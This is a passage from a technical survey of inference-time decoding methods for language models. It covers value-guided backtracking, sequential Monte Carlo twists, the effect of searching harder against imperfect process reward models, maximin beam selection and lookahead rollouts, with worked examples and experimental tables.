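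The remaining measure is the mean squared error of the soft value. Even if this error is small under both the base model and the target, a decoder with no access to the true final reward can miss good responses almost entirely. A large mistake on a rare prefix adds little to the mean squared error, but the decoder exponentiates the soft value, and steering can make that prefix common. Low average error on held-out text is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can guide the generation of a long text.

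### Stopping at the first finished response

In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB at the first finished response it reaches. This saves a lot of computation, but the theorems do not cover early stopping, and the result can again depend on the intermediate scores.

In the two-opening example with β = 0.25, the target begins with A 64% of the time. If the scorer gives both openings a weight of 4 and finished responses their exact weights, one-pass sampling begins with A half the time. VGB continues to a finished response with probability 0.61 from A and 0.47 from B; otherwise it deletes the opening and draws again. Its first finished response therefore begins with A 56% of the time, about halfway between the rates for one-pass sampling and the target.

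Setting each opening's weight to 40 makes deletion more likely and raises A's share to 62%. But VGB then has to try about nine openings per response, up from about two. The change would not affect one-pass sampling.

### Experiments with VGB

Rohatgi and colleagues repeated the letter example with trained scorers and strings of 5 to 10 letters. They trained a small network for each length on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 samples and repeated every setting ten times. They compared VGB with one-pass sampling, using true rewards for finished strings in both, so only the distributions could differ. VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with length. With the most training data, its number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length, as the theory predicts, but with little data it grew faster.

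One experiment used a parity task to test delayed scores. Each string had eight to ten blocks of four or five digits, and the reward required the last digit of each block to show whether the sum of the others was even. The scorer quickly learned to recognize a bad block once it was complete, but took much longer to learn to recognize one a digit earlier. A one-pass sampler that guesses on each block gets all of ten blocks right about once in 1,000 attempts. After the earliest training checkpoints, VGB found correct strings in less time than one-pass sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the string.

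One language-model experiment used a transformer trained on balanced strings of 32 round and square brackets, in which only 20% of the brackets were round. Given an opening of 16 round brackets, the transformer completed it correctly only 2.8% of the time. The scorer learned from 10,000 completions of that opening. The table gives results for 3,000 completions per method, and no method had access to true final rewards. Block best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of several candidate blocks, while block sampling picks one in proportion to the scores.

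| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| One-pass sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Block best-of-4, one token | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Block best-of-8, one token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Block best-of-32, eight tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Block sampling from 32, eight tokens | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
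| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

VGB combines high accuracy with variety, while the block methods sacrifice one for the other, but VGB takes 23 times as many steps as one-pass sampling. If a program could check finished strings, four one-pass attempts would take 68 steps in total and produce at least one correct string about 97% of the time. VGB's gain in accuracy is therefore most useful when no such check is available.

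The version with momentum tends to keep moving in the same direction, which avoids most of the steps. But in a separate comparison of distributions, it did no better than one-pass sampling.

That comparison used 12 unusual openings and true final rewards, and measured how often opening brackets appeared at each position. VGB had a lower error than one-pass sampling on all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. It took 416 steps on average, compared with 604 for writing full strings with the base model until one was correct. VGB therefore saved less than a third of the steps on these short strings, and it was less accurate, because the base-model method samples from the target exactly. The argument for using VGB depends on longer texts, where full drafts almost never succeed.

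In a programming task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases of up to 32 tokens for a Python function, using either VGB or one-pass sampling, both with true final rewards. VGB reproduced the target distribution of test-case lengths better, with an error of 69.8 (standard error 8.0) compared with 92.2 (standard error 6.6), which is moderate evidence. The two methods were about equal in the types of object in the test cases and the share of distinct test cases. VGB also had higher accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when the scorer used the model's internal features for only the latest token instead of their average over all tokens so far.

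The last task used no trained scorer. The same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. The usual method blocks every token that contains the letter, and one of its outputs misspelled a word as "hamburgars". For VGB, each prefix without an "e" got a score of α raised to the number of tokens left, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. A smaller α makes deletion less likely. Across a broad range of α, a larger language model assigned higher probability to VGB's sentences than to the usual method's, and GPT-4o-mini more often judged VGB's sentences more coherent.

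### Many texts at once

Another way to correct errors is to write many texts in parallel and adjust how many copies of each to keep. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the prefix score a twist function. The best possible twist is W(s), up to a constant for each length, so the scorer estimates the same quantity as in VGB.

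The method keeps K unfinished texts. At each step it extends every text by one token drawn from a proposal distribution q, which may be the base model or a steered version of it. Each text then gets the weight

[p(v | s)/q(v | s)] · [Ŵ(sv)/Ŵ(s)].

The left-hand ratio corrects for drawing from q instead of the base model, and the right-hand ratio measures how much the new token raised the score. The method draws K texts from the current set in proportion to these weights, with replacement, so it may copy promising texts several times and drop poor ones. At the last token, the exact weight exp(r(y)/β) replaces Ŵ(sv), and the method can then pick one finished text in proportion to the final weights.

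If the proposal is the one-pass sampler itself, the weight is the average of Ŵ(sv) under the base model, divided by Ŵ(s). This weight is 1 if the scorer is consistent. In the letter example with ε = 0.1, it is 0.955 when s ends in a and 1.05 when s ends in b. Multiplying the shares of 52.4% and 47.6% by these weights makes them equal. Resampling therefore corrects the bias one step later, whereas VGB would correct it by deleting text.

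If the final weights are exact, the method's estimate of Z, the constant that normalizes the target distribution, is correct on average for any twists. But a text picked from a finite set of K texts does not follow the target exactly, and K may need to be very large if the twists or proposals are poor. In the two-opening example at β = 0.25, the target gives the best response a probability of 55%. With four texts, equal twists for the openings, and the base model as the proposal, the best response appears among the texts only 19% of the time, so the method cannot return it more often than that.

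Zhao and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds on log Z. A sampler's distance from the target is at most the gap between these bounds, so developers can use the gap to test a decoder. Computing the upper bound requires an exact sample from the target.

Rohatgi and colleagues point out that such particle methods usually have no guarantee for a fixed amount of computation and do not backtrack. If resampling eliminates every text with a certain opening, that opening is gone for the rest of the run. But a computer can extend all K texts at the same time, while VGB must take its steps one after another.

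Both methods need a trustworthy final reward because it corrects the earlier scores. They also need enough computation for the correction to take effect. VGB may not reach a finished response if it takes too few steps, and resampling does nothing with only one text.

### How far back a search needs to go

Some users want one correct answer as soon as possible and do not care about matching a distribution. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) studies how to reach one with the fewest generated steps when the search may resume from any prefix it has seen. It scores a prefix by the expected number of steps the best strategy still needs from there.

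If these numbers are exact, the best strategy is to generate a next step from the current prefix, keep it if the new prefix needs fewer steps than the current one, and otherwise discard it and try again. The search never has to go back more than one step, because it leaves a prefix only for a better one and the exact numbers never change. The prefixes it visits form a path with single discarded steps branching off it, which is the caterpillar of the title.

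If each evaluation has fresh random noise, the search can average repeated evaluations and still finish in a number of steps polynomial in the optimum. But if an adversary can set each evaluation anywhere within a small percentage of its true value, every strategy may need exponentially many steps. In the proof, all prefixes near the start appear to lie on the right path.

This does not contradict Theorem 4.1, which allows constant-factor errors in the weight. If the chance of success halves with every remaining step and 100 steps are left, a 10% error in the number of steps changes the weight by a factor of about 1,000.

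Because the strict rule could get stuck after one bad estimate, Azarmehr and colleagues used GPT-4 to test a variant that can resume from any earlier prefix and favors those with better estimates. Their experiments therefore do not show that going back one step is enough in practice. On 100 instances of the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24, the variant solved 81% using 15,300 tokens on average. Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores many partial solutions level by level, solved 74% with 19,200 tokens. With only 100 games, the seven-point gap could be due to chance. On 20 small crosswords, the variant solved three and a shortened version of Tree of Thoughts solved one.

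### Revision by adding noise

Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, extend VGB to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image or a robot's path in stages. These models have no direct equivalent of deleting a token, so the method backtracks by adding noise. Jeon and Tao also describe an earlier extension of VGB to masked diffusion models.

As with VGB, exact rewards for finished samples make the long-run distribution equal to the target, whatever the scores at noisy stages. A less accurate scorer only slows convergence. However, the steps that add noise must match those that remove it. Otherwise, the long-run distribution can be wrong, and running the method for longer will not fix it.

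In a test with a known two-dimensional target and a badly distorted scorer, the distance from the target fell from 2.78 after 512 finished samples per chain to 1.07 after 32,768. With an exact scorer it was 1.00. The distortion remained with sequential Monte Carlo using a limited number of samples, and also with another method that repeatedly adds and removes noise but lacks VGB's balancing rule, so going back is not enough by itself to correct it.

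For images and robot planning, Jeon and Tao used faster versions of the search, and the guarantee does not cover all of them. In planning tasks with several robots, their method found collision-free paths in 84.8% of cases at the largest budget, compared with 71.2% for the best alternative. At small budgets it did worse than two of the alternatives, probably because scoring the intermediate stages used up part of the budget.

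## Why searching harder against an imperfect score can make results worse

The errors in the delayed-score and letter examples grew even though the decoder wrote only one text. Choosing among many candidates adds another problem, since a prefix can score highest because of a large positive error. A decoder that keeps the highest-scoring of sixteen prefixes therefore tends to keep one whose score is too high.

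### The luckiest error

As in FaRMA's training, the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, even when each score is unbiased. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest error averages about 1.0 standard deviations among 4 candidates, 1.8 among 16 and 2.3 among 64.

When the prefixes differ in quality, part of the top scorer's lead over the average comes from higher quality and the rest from scoring error. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of sixteen scores is about 0.25 above the average, and half of that lead comes from quality. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead, the lead is about 0.56, of which only 0.06 comes from quality.

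Search makes this kind of choice at every step, while best-of-N makes it once, after the drafts are complete. If each round of pruning keeps a viable prefix with probability 0.95, the chance of still having one after 20 rounds is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To reach 90%, each round would have to keep one 99.5% of the time.

Random errors in the score limit how much a larger pool of candidates can help, but they do not by themselves make it harmful. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every candidate and are unrelated to quality, a higher score always means higher expected quality. In that case, drawing more candidates from the same source cannot lower the expected quality of the highest-scoring one.

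Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In their model, one candidate is correct and the others are equally wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of σ. They predict that search helps with up to about

1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

candidates and does harm beyond that. The formula marks roughly where the best wrong candidate's score overtakes the correct one's on average, which is different from the point where selection does worse than no selection. For Δ = σ, the limit is 2.6 candidates. Yet among sixteen candidates, the correct one still gets the highest score 26% of the time, while a random pick would find it only 6% of the time.

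A larger pool can do harm when some bad prefixes consistently score higher than good ones. Suppose 20% of candidates are good and score 0.8, 79% are bad and score 0.3, and 1% contain a persuasive mistake and score 0.95. The decoder picks a good candidate 57% of the time from a pool of 4 and 83% from a pool of 16. This drops to 53% with 64 candidates and 8% with 256, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a persuasive mistake. The winning score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

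The experiments by Dalal and colleagues fit this distinction. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, with beam widths from one to four. When the PRM Math-Shepherd scored the steps, a width of four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points over a single sample. When the score was the model's own confidence, measured by perplexity, accuracy in the three models changed by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. Each drop is at most about one and a half standard errors. If the drops are real, a systematic bias toward predictable wording would explain them better than random noise in the score.

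A beam of width four generates sixteen candidates per step, so these gains over one sample do not show that search beats best-of-N with the same compute. Accuracy with the PRM was highest at the largest width tested, so the experiments do not show at what width accuracy starts to fall.

### Viable prefixes and dead ends

Joo and Klabjan analyze the same selection effect over a whole search. They divide prefixes into viable ones, which can still lead to a correct answer, and dead ends, which cannot. They model the PRM's score as the prefix's true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise. The bound on the bias and the spread of the noise stay the same or shrink as the text gets longer, since longer prefixes contain more evidence about the answer.

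Suppose a greedy decoder chooses among V viable prefixes and D dead ends. Let g be the largest lead, before noise, of any viable prefix over any dead end, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Joo and Klabjan prove that, for any number a,

probability of choosing a dead end ≥ Φ(a)^V · [1 − Φ(a + g)^D],

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The proof sets a cutoff at a standard deviations above the best viable prefix's noise-free score. The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that every viable prefix stays below the cutoff. The bracket is a lower bound on the chance that at least one dead end gets above it. When both happen, the decoder picks a dead end.

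A beam of width w loses every viable prefix only if at least w dead ends outscore all of them, so the bracketed term becomes the probability that at least w dead ends score above the cutoff. The table applies both bounds to sixteen candidates, where each viable prefix scores one standard deviation higher on average than each dead end. It also gives the actual risk of keeping no viable prefix, and the risk if the decoder chose at random.

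| Viable prefixes among 16 | Prefixes kept | Lower bound | Actual risk | Risk with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 14% | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | under 1% | 2.5% | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 49% | 74% | 94% |
| 1 | 4 | 23% | 39% | 75% |

The bounds are loose, so they prove that the danger exists but give a poor estimate of its size. Keeping four prefixes instead of one reduces the risk sharply when several prefixes are viable, and much less when only one is. The scorer is better than chance in every row, even those where it usually fails.

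The risks compound as the search goes deeper. If the odds for four viable prefixes held at each of ten steps, greedy choice would stay on a viable path about 2% of the time, and a beam of four about 77%. Joo and Klabjan write in their abstract that dead ends are more likely to receive spuriously high scores at greater depth, but in their model the noise never grows with depth. The theorem shows only that a longer text gives the search more chances to make a fatal choice.

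A weak base model makes this problem worse because it proposes fewer viable prefixes and more dead ends that could outscore them. Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is viable, but also adds dead ends. The net effect depends on the score's errors. Under the random-noise conditions described earlier, extra candidates help on balance, but they can hurt when the score overrates a class of dead ends.

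Few prefixes are dead ends, because a language model can still correct an earlier mistake. The product of risks therefore describes real text only to the extent that such corrections are rare.

### A beam with less in common

If the scorer overrates one flawed idea, it will probably overrate every prefix that uses it, and ordinary beam search may fill the whole beam with them. Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin selection, chooses the m prefixes with the highest value of

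total score − B × √(sum of similarities over all pairs).

The sum counts each pair in both orders and each prefix with itself. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and is computed from the PRM's internal representations of the prefixes. Suppose two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated prefix scores 0.80. With B = 0.5, the pair of near-copies gets 1.78 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.78. The top scorer and the unrelated prefix get 1.70 − 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.99, so the method keeps this pair instead.

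If similar prefixes have similar errors, and B limits the size of the error function in a suitable sense, then a theorem shows that the penalty is exactly the largest total error the chosen set could have. Maximin selection therefore picks the set whose worst-case true value is highest. In practice B is unknown, so Joo and Klabjan estimate it from how much the PRM's step scores vary within a solution. This estimate is a heuristic, so the guarantee does not hold in practice. The method also cannot help greedy choice, which picks one prefix at a time, because the penalty is the same for any set of one prefix.

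They tested it with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from Skywork and two small base models, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Every method generated the same number N of texts in parallel. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four problem sets. The last column averages the relative gain on each set, as Joo and Klabjan do.

| Base model and N | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin | Relative gain over beam search |
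|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 48.7% | 45.5% | 49.5% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 49.9% | 49.4% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 40.4% | 39.7% | 41.2% | 26% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 41.1% | 43.1% | 44.5% | 9% |

Joo and Klabjan report an average improvement of 17–35% relative to PRM-guided beam search, not best-of-N, but their detailed results give 3% to 28%. The large percentages come mostly from AIME, where accuracy is so low that a few more correct answers can double it. For Phi with N = 16 on AIME 2024, the rise from 4.4% to 8.9% is four more correct answers in 90 attempts. Across all sixteen comparisons, maximin gained about 2 percentage points over beam search and 1.4 over best-of-N.

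Even so, maximin matched or beat best-of-N in every comparison, by up to 4.5 points, while ordinary PRM beam search did worse than best-of-N in nine of the sixteen. The change added 0.27% to the running time at N = 16. Since both searches used the same PRM, some of ordinary beam search's weakness came from how it used the scores.

Joo and Klabjan also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. At the highest noise level, beam search lost 16.9% of its original accuracy and maximin lost 5.4%. Because the noise was independent for each score, this test does not show how well maximin handles the shared errors it was designed for.

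### When repeated sampling overtakes search

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes full solutions independently. The measure was coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, wrote the solutions. One kind of scorer predicted the chance of a correct final answer, and the other, a PRM, predicted whether each step was correct.

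When each method produced one finished solution, search was well ahead, by over 20 percentage points with the PRM on GSM8K. That lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 search was about 5 points behind. The next table gives the difference on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that search covered more problems. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and Yu and colleagues left them out of the training data for the last column.

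| Scorer and finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Chance of success, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Step correctness, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Step correctness, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

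The comparison favors search because Yu and colleagues match the number of finished solutions, not the amount of generated text. The search generated eight candidates per step for every path it kept, so it wrote roughly eight times as much text. Even so, it covered fewer problems at 32 solutions. The extra computation partly explains its lead at one solution.

Coverage matters most when a program can check every answer, as in theorem proving. Without a checker, someone has to choose one solution and may miss some of the extra correct answers that repeated sampling produces. The experiment therefore shows that pruning removes useful variety, but it doesn't show that a user who needs one answer would do worse with search.

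To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They generated 4 or 16 trial endings for each candidate and counted the candidate as valid if any ending was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failures, valid candidates were available but the search kept none of them, so the researchers attributed these failures to the scorer.

That share is probably too high on hard problems. Suppose all 64 candidates have the same 0.5% chance of success, so none is better than another. With 16 endings each, at least one candidate will almost certainly look valid by luck. A search that keeps eight would miss all the apparently valid ones 53% of the time, and these misses would be counted as scorer errors even though pruning had lost nothing.

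Yu and colleagues compared keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates with drawing candidates at random, weighted by exp(score/T). At T = 10, weights for scores between 0 and 1 differ by at most 11%, so the draw is almost uniform. Yet the random draw retained a valid candidate more often, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of two levels missing from the training data. This may be because the top eight often share a mistake that a random draw avoids. However, the test measured only whether at least one valid candidate survived the selection steps, not whether the most promising ones did or whether the finished answers improved.

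### Twenty-three problem sets

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured the accuracy of a single chosen answer and the number of tokens each method generated. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored them. The table gives averages over 23 problem sets. Best-of-8 used the PRM's score for the last step of each solution.

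| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) | Searches or drafts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 | 98.2% |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 | 97.9% |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 | 96.5% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 | 52.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 | 97.8% |

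Beam search generated two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8 and was slightly less accurate, though the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.19). Greedy choice gives the most direct test of searching harder, and raising its number of candidates from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens used without improving accuracy. With only 6 candidates, greedy choice came within about one point of best-of-8 and used a third fewer tokens.

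Greedy best-first search did badly largely because it used its budget moving among unfinished texts and reached a final answer only about half the time. This result is better evidence of how search behaves without a strong incentive to finish than of how well the PRM recognizes a good step.

Monte Carlo tree search scores a prefix by completing it. One problem set lowers its average, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, but tree search uses eleven times as many tokens.

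Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weak results to the PRM's scores for early steps. The correlation between score and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline would occur even with perfect forecasts, because the outcome of an early prefix is still partly open. If every prefix had a 50% chance of success, perfect scores would have no correlation with the result. The two figures also cover different mixtures of problems, because only long solutions have a prefix ten steps from the end. The decline shows that early scores are a weaker basis for pruning, but it doesn't show how much better training could improve them.

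The PRM also misjudged some finished solutions. At least one of the eight drafts was correct on 79.8% of problems, but best-of-8 scored about seven points lower. The PRM's scores correlated more strongly with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training problems, than on the other sets. Even there, beam search had no clear advantage, scoring 96.6% against 96.4% on GSM8K and 86.8% against 88.2% on MATH.

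Cinquin and colleagues measured these accuracies and correlations with one generator and one scorer. They expect other PRMs with the same weaknesses to give similar results, but their experiment cannot show that.

### Do harder problems favor search?

The test problems in these results may have been too easy, but the evidence for this is mixed. Best-of-N has little left to gain when full drafts usually succeed, and search should do best when a complete correct draft is rare. In Cinquin and colleagues' AIME results, beam search solved 14 of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, while best-of-8 solved 9. On OlympiadBench, another hard set, beam search did worse, scoring 46.1% against 48.4%.

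Results with weaker generators also partly support the reply. A\*-Decoding beat best-of-64 with the Llama models but not with the stronger Qwen models. Among the models Dalal and colleagues tested, the weakest gained the most from PRM-guided search.

Yu and colleagues found the opposite as problems got harder. Search had a smaller lead on Level 5 than on Levels 2 to 4 when each method produced one solution. When each produced 32, search trailed by much more on Level 5 than on Level 1. Full drafts are less likely to succeed on hard problems, but these problems also leave fewer viable prefixes and often fall outside the scorer's training data. Harder problems therefore favor search only if the scorer can still identify a good early step.

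### Do better scorers favor search?

The clearest evidence comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer on 2.5 million solutions to predict, at any token in a solution, the chance that it will reach a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote the endings used in training and was also the model the scorer steered in the main test.

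One experiment compared beam search with a weighted vote on 120 problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions, using each of four scorers. The weighted vote adds up the scores of independent solutions that reach the same answer. Beam search ended with the same kind of vote, and both methods had a budget of 256 generations, so the difference in their results measures the value of pruning.

| Scorer | Weighted vote without search | Search | Gain from search |
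|---|---|---|---|
| New scorer | 43.2% | 45.7% | 2.5 points |
| Scorer trained on pairs of solutions | 40.6% | 42.3% | 1.7 points |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 41.2% | 41.6% | 0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% | 0.4 points |

Cinquin and colleagues used the same PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and with a different generator it again gave search almost no advantage. The new scorer gave search a larger advantage in all four competitions. The gain is only about three problems, and the reported errors are 1.0 and 1.4 points, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

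Wang and colleagues also compared blocks of 4,096 tokens instead of single steps and kept half the candidates each time. Their search therefore made far fewer irreversible choices than one that prunes after every line, and the selection effect had less influence on each choice.

A better scorer can help just as much without any search. Plain majority voting reached 39.7%, and weighting the votes with the new scorer added 3.5 points, more than search added afterward. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer that rates computer programs one function at a time and used it only to choose among eight finished programs. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on a coding benchmark from 77.1% to 80.9%. A developer who improves a scorer should therefore rerun best-of-N with it before attributing any gain to search.

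Search has also done well outside mathematics. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching documents, used a learned value model to guide many small search trees and a weighted vote to combine their answers. It reached 70.4% on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, while parallel sampling levelled off at a lower accuracy. Taking the highest-scoring answer did worse than voting, as one would expect if the top score is often partly luck.

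In image generation, Jeon and Tao compared a search that only moves forward with one that can also add noise and try again. At about 65,000 model evaluations, the average reward was 47.9 for the forward-only search and 52.0 for the other. On a set of face images, a separate quality measure improved along with the reward, so the higher reward did not come only from errors in the scorer.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested search over ideas for training a small language model. GPT-5 proposed ideas in batches of 80 and could build on the measured results of earlier batches. From the second batch on, this search beat best-of-N with the same number of proposals. The feedback came from running each finished idea, so the result supports search with reliable feedback but is not evidence about scores for unfinished text.

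It is still unclear how much of a good scorer's advantage carries over to a different generator. Wang and colleagues used their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer to steer models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and search beat a plain majority vote by 5.9 and 1.4 points, respectively. They did not report a weighted vote for these models, so some or all of the gain may come from using the scorer in the final vote rather than to guide the search. On AIME 2025, search with the larger model scored 7.4 points below the plain vote. Separating the two effects would require comparing search with a weighted vote that uses the same scorer, generator and token budget but no pruning.

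## Completing the text before judging it

Most scorers must predict how an unfinished text will end. With lookahead, the decoder instead completes each candidate one or more times, scores the finished texts, and keeps the candidate whose completions scored best. It then usually discards these trial completions, called rollouts, and repeats the process at the next step. This method suits a reward model trained only on finished responses, because the model scores only finished text.

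### What trial endings measure

If the base model writes the rollouts by ordinary sampling, their mean reward is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's average value. A single estimate can be far off, but the errors average out over many repetitions. This method also doesn't require training a scorer on prefixes.

A single estimate can be far off. Opening A's endings score 1.0 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average value is 0.1. A greedy rollout, which always takes the most probable continuation, reaches an ending that scores 0 every time it is run. Eight random rollouts all miss the good ending 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the standard error of their mean is 0.11, slightly more than the average value. It takes 22 random rollouts to have a 90% chance of seeing the good ending at least once.

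If the decoder compares means, more rollouts make it less likely to pick A, because B's average value is higher. The decoder picks A 10% of the time with one random rollout from each opening, about 5% of the time with eight, and never with very many.

If a decoder instead compares the best of eight rollouts from each opening, it picks A 57% of the time. But the best of a few rollouts is only a lower bound on the best reachable value, and it tends to rise with more rollouts, so a comparison is fair only if every candidate gets the same number.

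Rollouts can also estimate the mean of exp(reward/β), which is the exact weight for sampling from the target distribution. That estimate is unbiased too, but it depends even more on rare endings. At β = 0.1, A's true soft value is 0.77, but estimates from eight rollouts are 0 in 43% of cases and 0.79 or more in the rest.

All these estimates still assume that the base model writes the rest of the text. A decoder that compared every possible ending of A would score 1.0 instead of 0.1.

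### What full rollouts cost

Suppose a response has 10 steps, and at each step the decoder compares 4 candidates using 8 rollouts each, or 32 rollouts per step. Each rollout has 9 steps left to write after the first step, 8 after the second, and so on down to none after the last, which adds up to 45. Multiplying by 32 gives 1,440 steps, and the candidates themselves add 40. The total of 1,480 steps is as much text as 148 full responses.

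For n steps, k candidates and m rollouts, the cost in full responses is

k + k · m · (n − 1)/2.

Choosing every token of a 500-token response this way would cost about 8,000 full responses.

The same compute budget would cover best-of-148, which can easily work better. Suppose the base model gets each of the 10 steps right half the time, and only a response with no wrong step earns a reward. Best-of-148 then finds a correct response 13% of the time, while lookahead with 4 candidates and 8 rollouts each finds one about 3% of the time. Even after a correct first step, a rollout succeeds only once in 512 attempts. Eight rollouts therefore nearly always score zero whether the step was right or wrong, and the decoder usually has to pick a step at random. If it returned any successful rollout instead of discarding it, its success rate would also be about 13%.

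All-or-nothing rewards are the hardest case. If the reward were the share of correct steps, every rollout would provide some information. Small differences still take many rollouts to detect. If one candidate succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, running eight rollouts of each identifies the better one about two times in three. Raising that to 95% takes about 130 rollouts of each.

### A guarantee for a fixed writer

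A greedy rollout has no sampling error, because a given model always completes the same text in the same way. In *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, Li and Bertsekas (2024) use greedy rollouts to search for the most probable sequence of words. At each step, their decoder tries each possible next word, completes the text greedily, and keeps the word whose completed text is most probable. Because the rollouts have no sampling error, they can prove that the resulting sequence is never less probable than the one greedy decoding produces on its own.

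The proof works backwards from the end of the text. Assume lookahead does at least as well as greedy decoding from every prefix one word longer than the current one. Lookahead's candidates include the word greedy decoding would choose, so the word it picks has a greedy ending at least as good as the one from greedy decoding's word. By the assumption, continuing with lookahead after the picked word does at least as well as that word's greedy ending. The same argument works for any reward given to the finished text.

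A method that does at least as well as greedy decoding can still fall far short of the best sequence. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, the first word repeats itself with probability 0.6 and leads to a second word with probability 0.4. The second word leads back to the first with probability 0.6 and on to a third with probability 0.4. The third then repeats forever. Over 20 steps, greedy decoding repeats the first word, a sequence with a probability of about 1 in 27,000. Going through the second word to the third and staying there has a probability of 0.16. Greedy rollouts miss this sequence because every rollout from the second word goes back to the first. The decoder finds it only if it tries every pair of next words before starting the rollouts.

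Li and Bertsekas also tested the method on 50 random networks of 100 states, with sequences of 100 steps. Lookahead closed roughly 60% to 90% of the gap between greedy decoding and the best possible sequence. Stopping each rollout after ten steps did almost as well, although the guarantee doesn't cover truncated rollouts. With q candidates and m steps per rollout, lookahead takes qm + 1 times as much computation as greedy decoding.

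The rollouts can also come from a decoder that uses lookahead, which brings them closer to what the steered model would generate. Adding enough layers of lookahead gives the most probable sequence. But in the example with 10 steps, 4 candidates and 8 rollouts, one extra layer increases the computation from the equivalent of 148 full responses to about 13,000.

### NeuroLogic A\*esque

*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and influential use of lookahead with language models, in which the decoder looks only a few tokens ahead. The goal was to have GPT-2 write sentences containing certain words. In the paper's opening illustration, "summer" is a more probable next word than "winter", but the sentence also has to contain "snow". Looking ahead shows that "snow" is more likely to appear after "winter".

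Their decoder is a beam search that scores each candidate by the log-probability of the text so far, credit for required phrases it has begun, and a bonus for required phrases likely to come later. To compute the bonus, the decoder has the model write a short continuation and takes the highest probability the model gives a missing phrase at any point in it. The phrase doesn't have to appear in the continuation, so this gives more information than checking whether it does.

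Lu and colleagues compared several ways of writing the continuation. Greedy lookahead writes only the most probable one, beam lookahead keeps the several most probable, and sampled lookahead draws some at random. All three performed about equally well, and greedy lookahead was the fastest.

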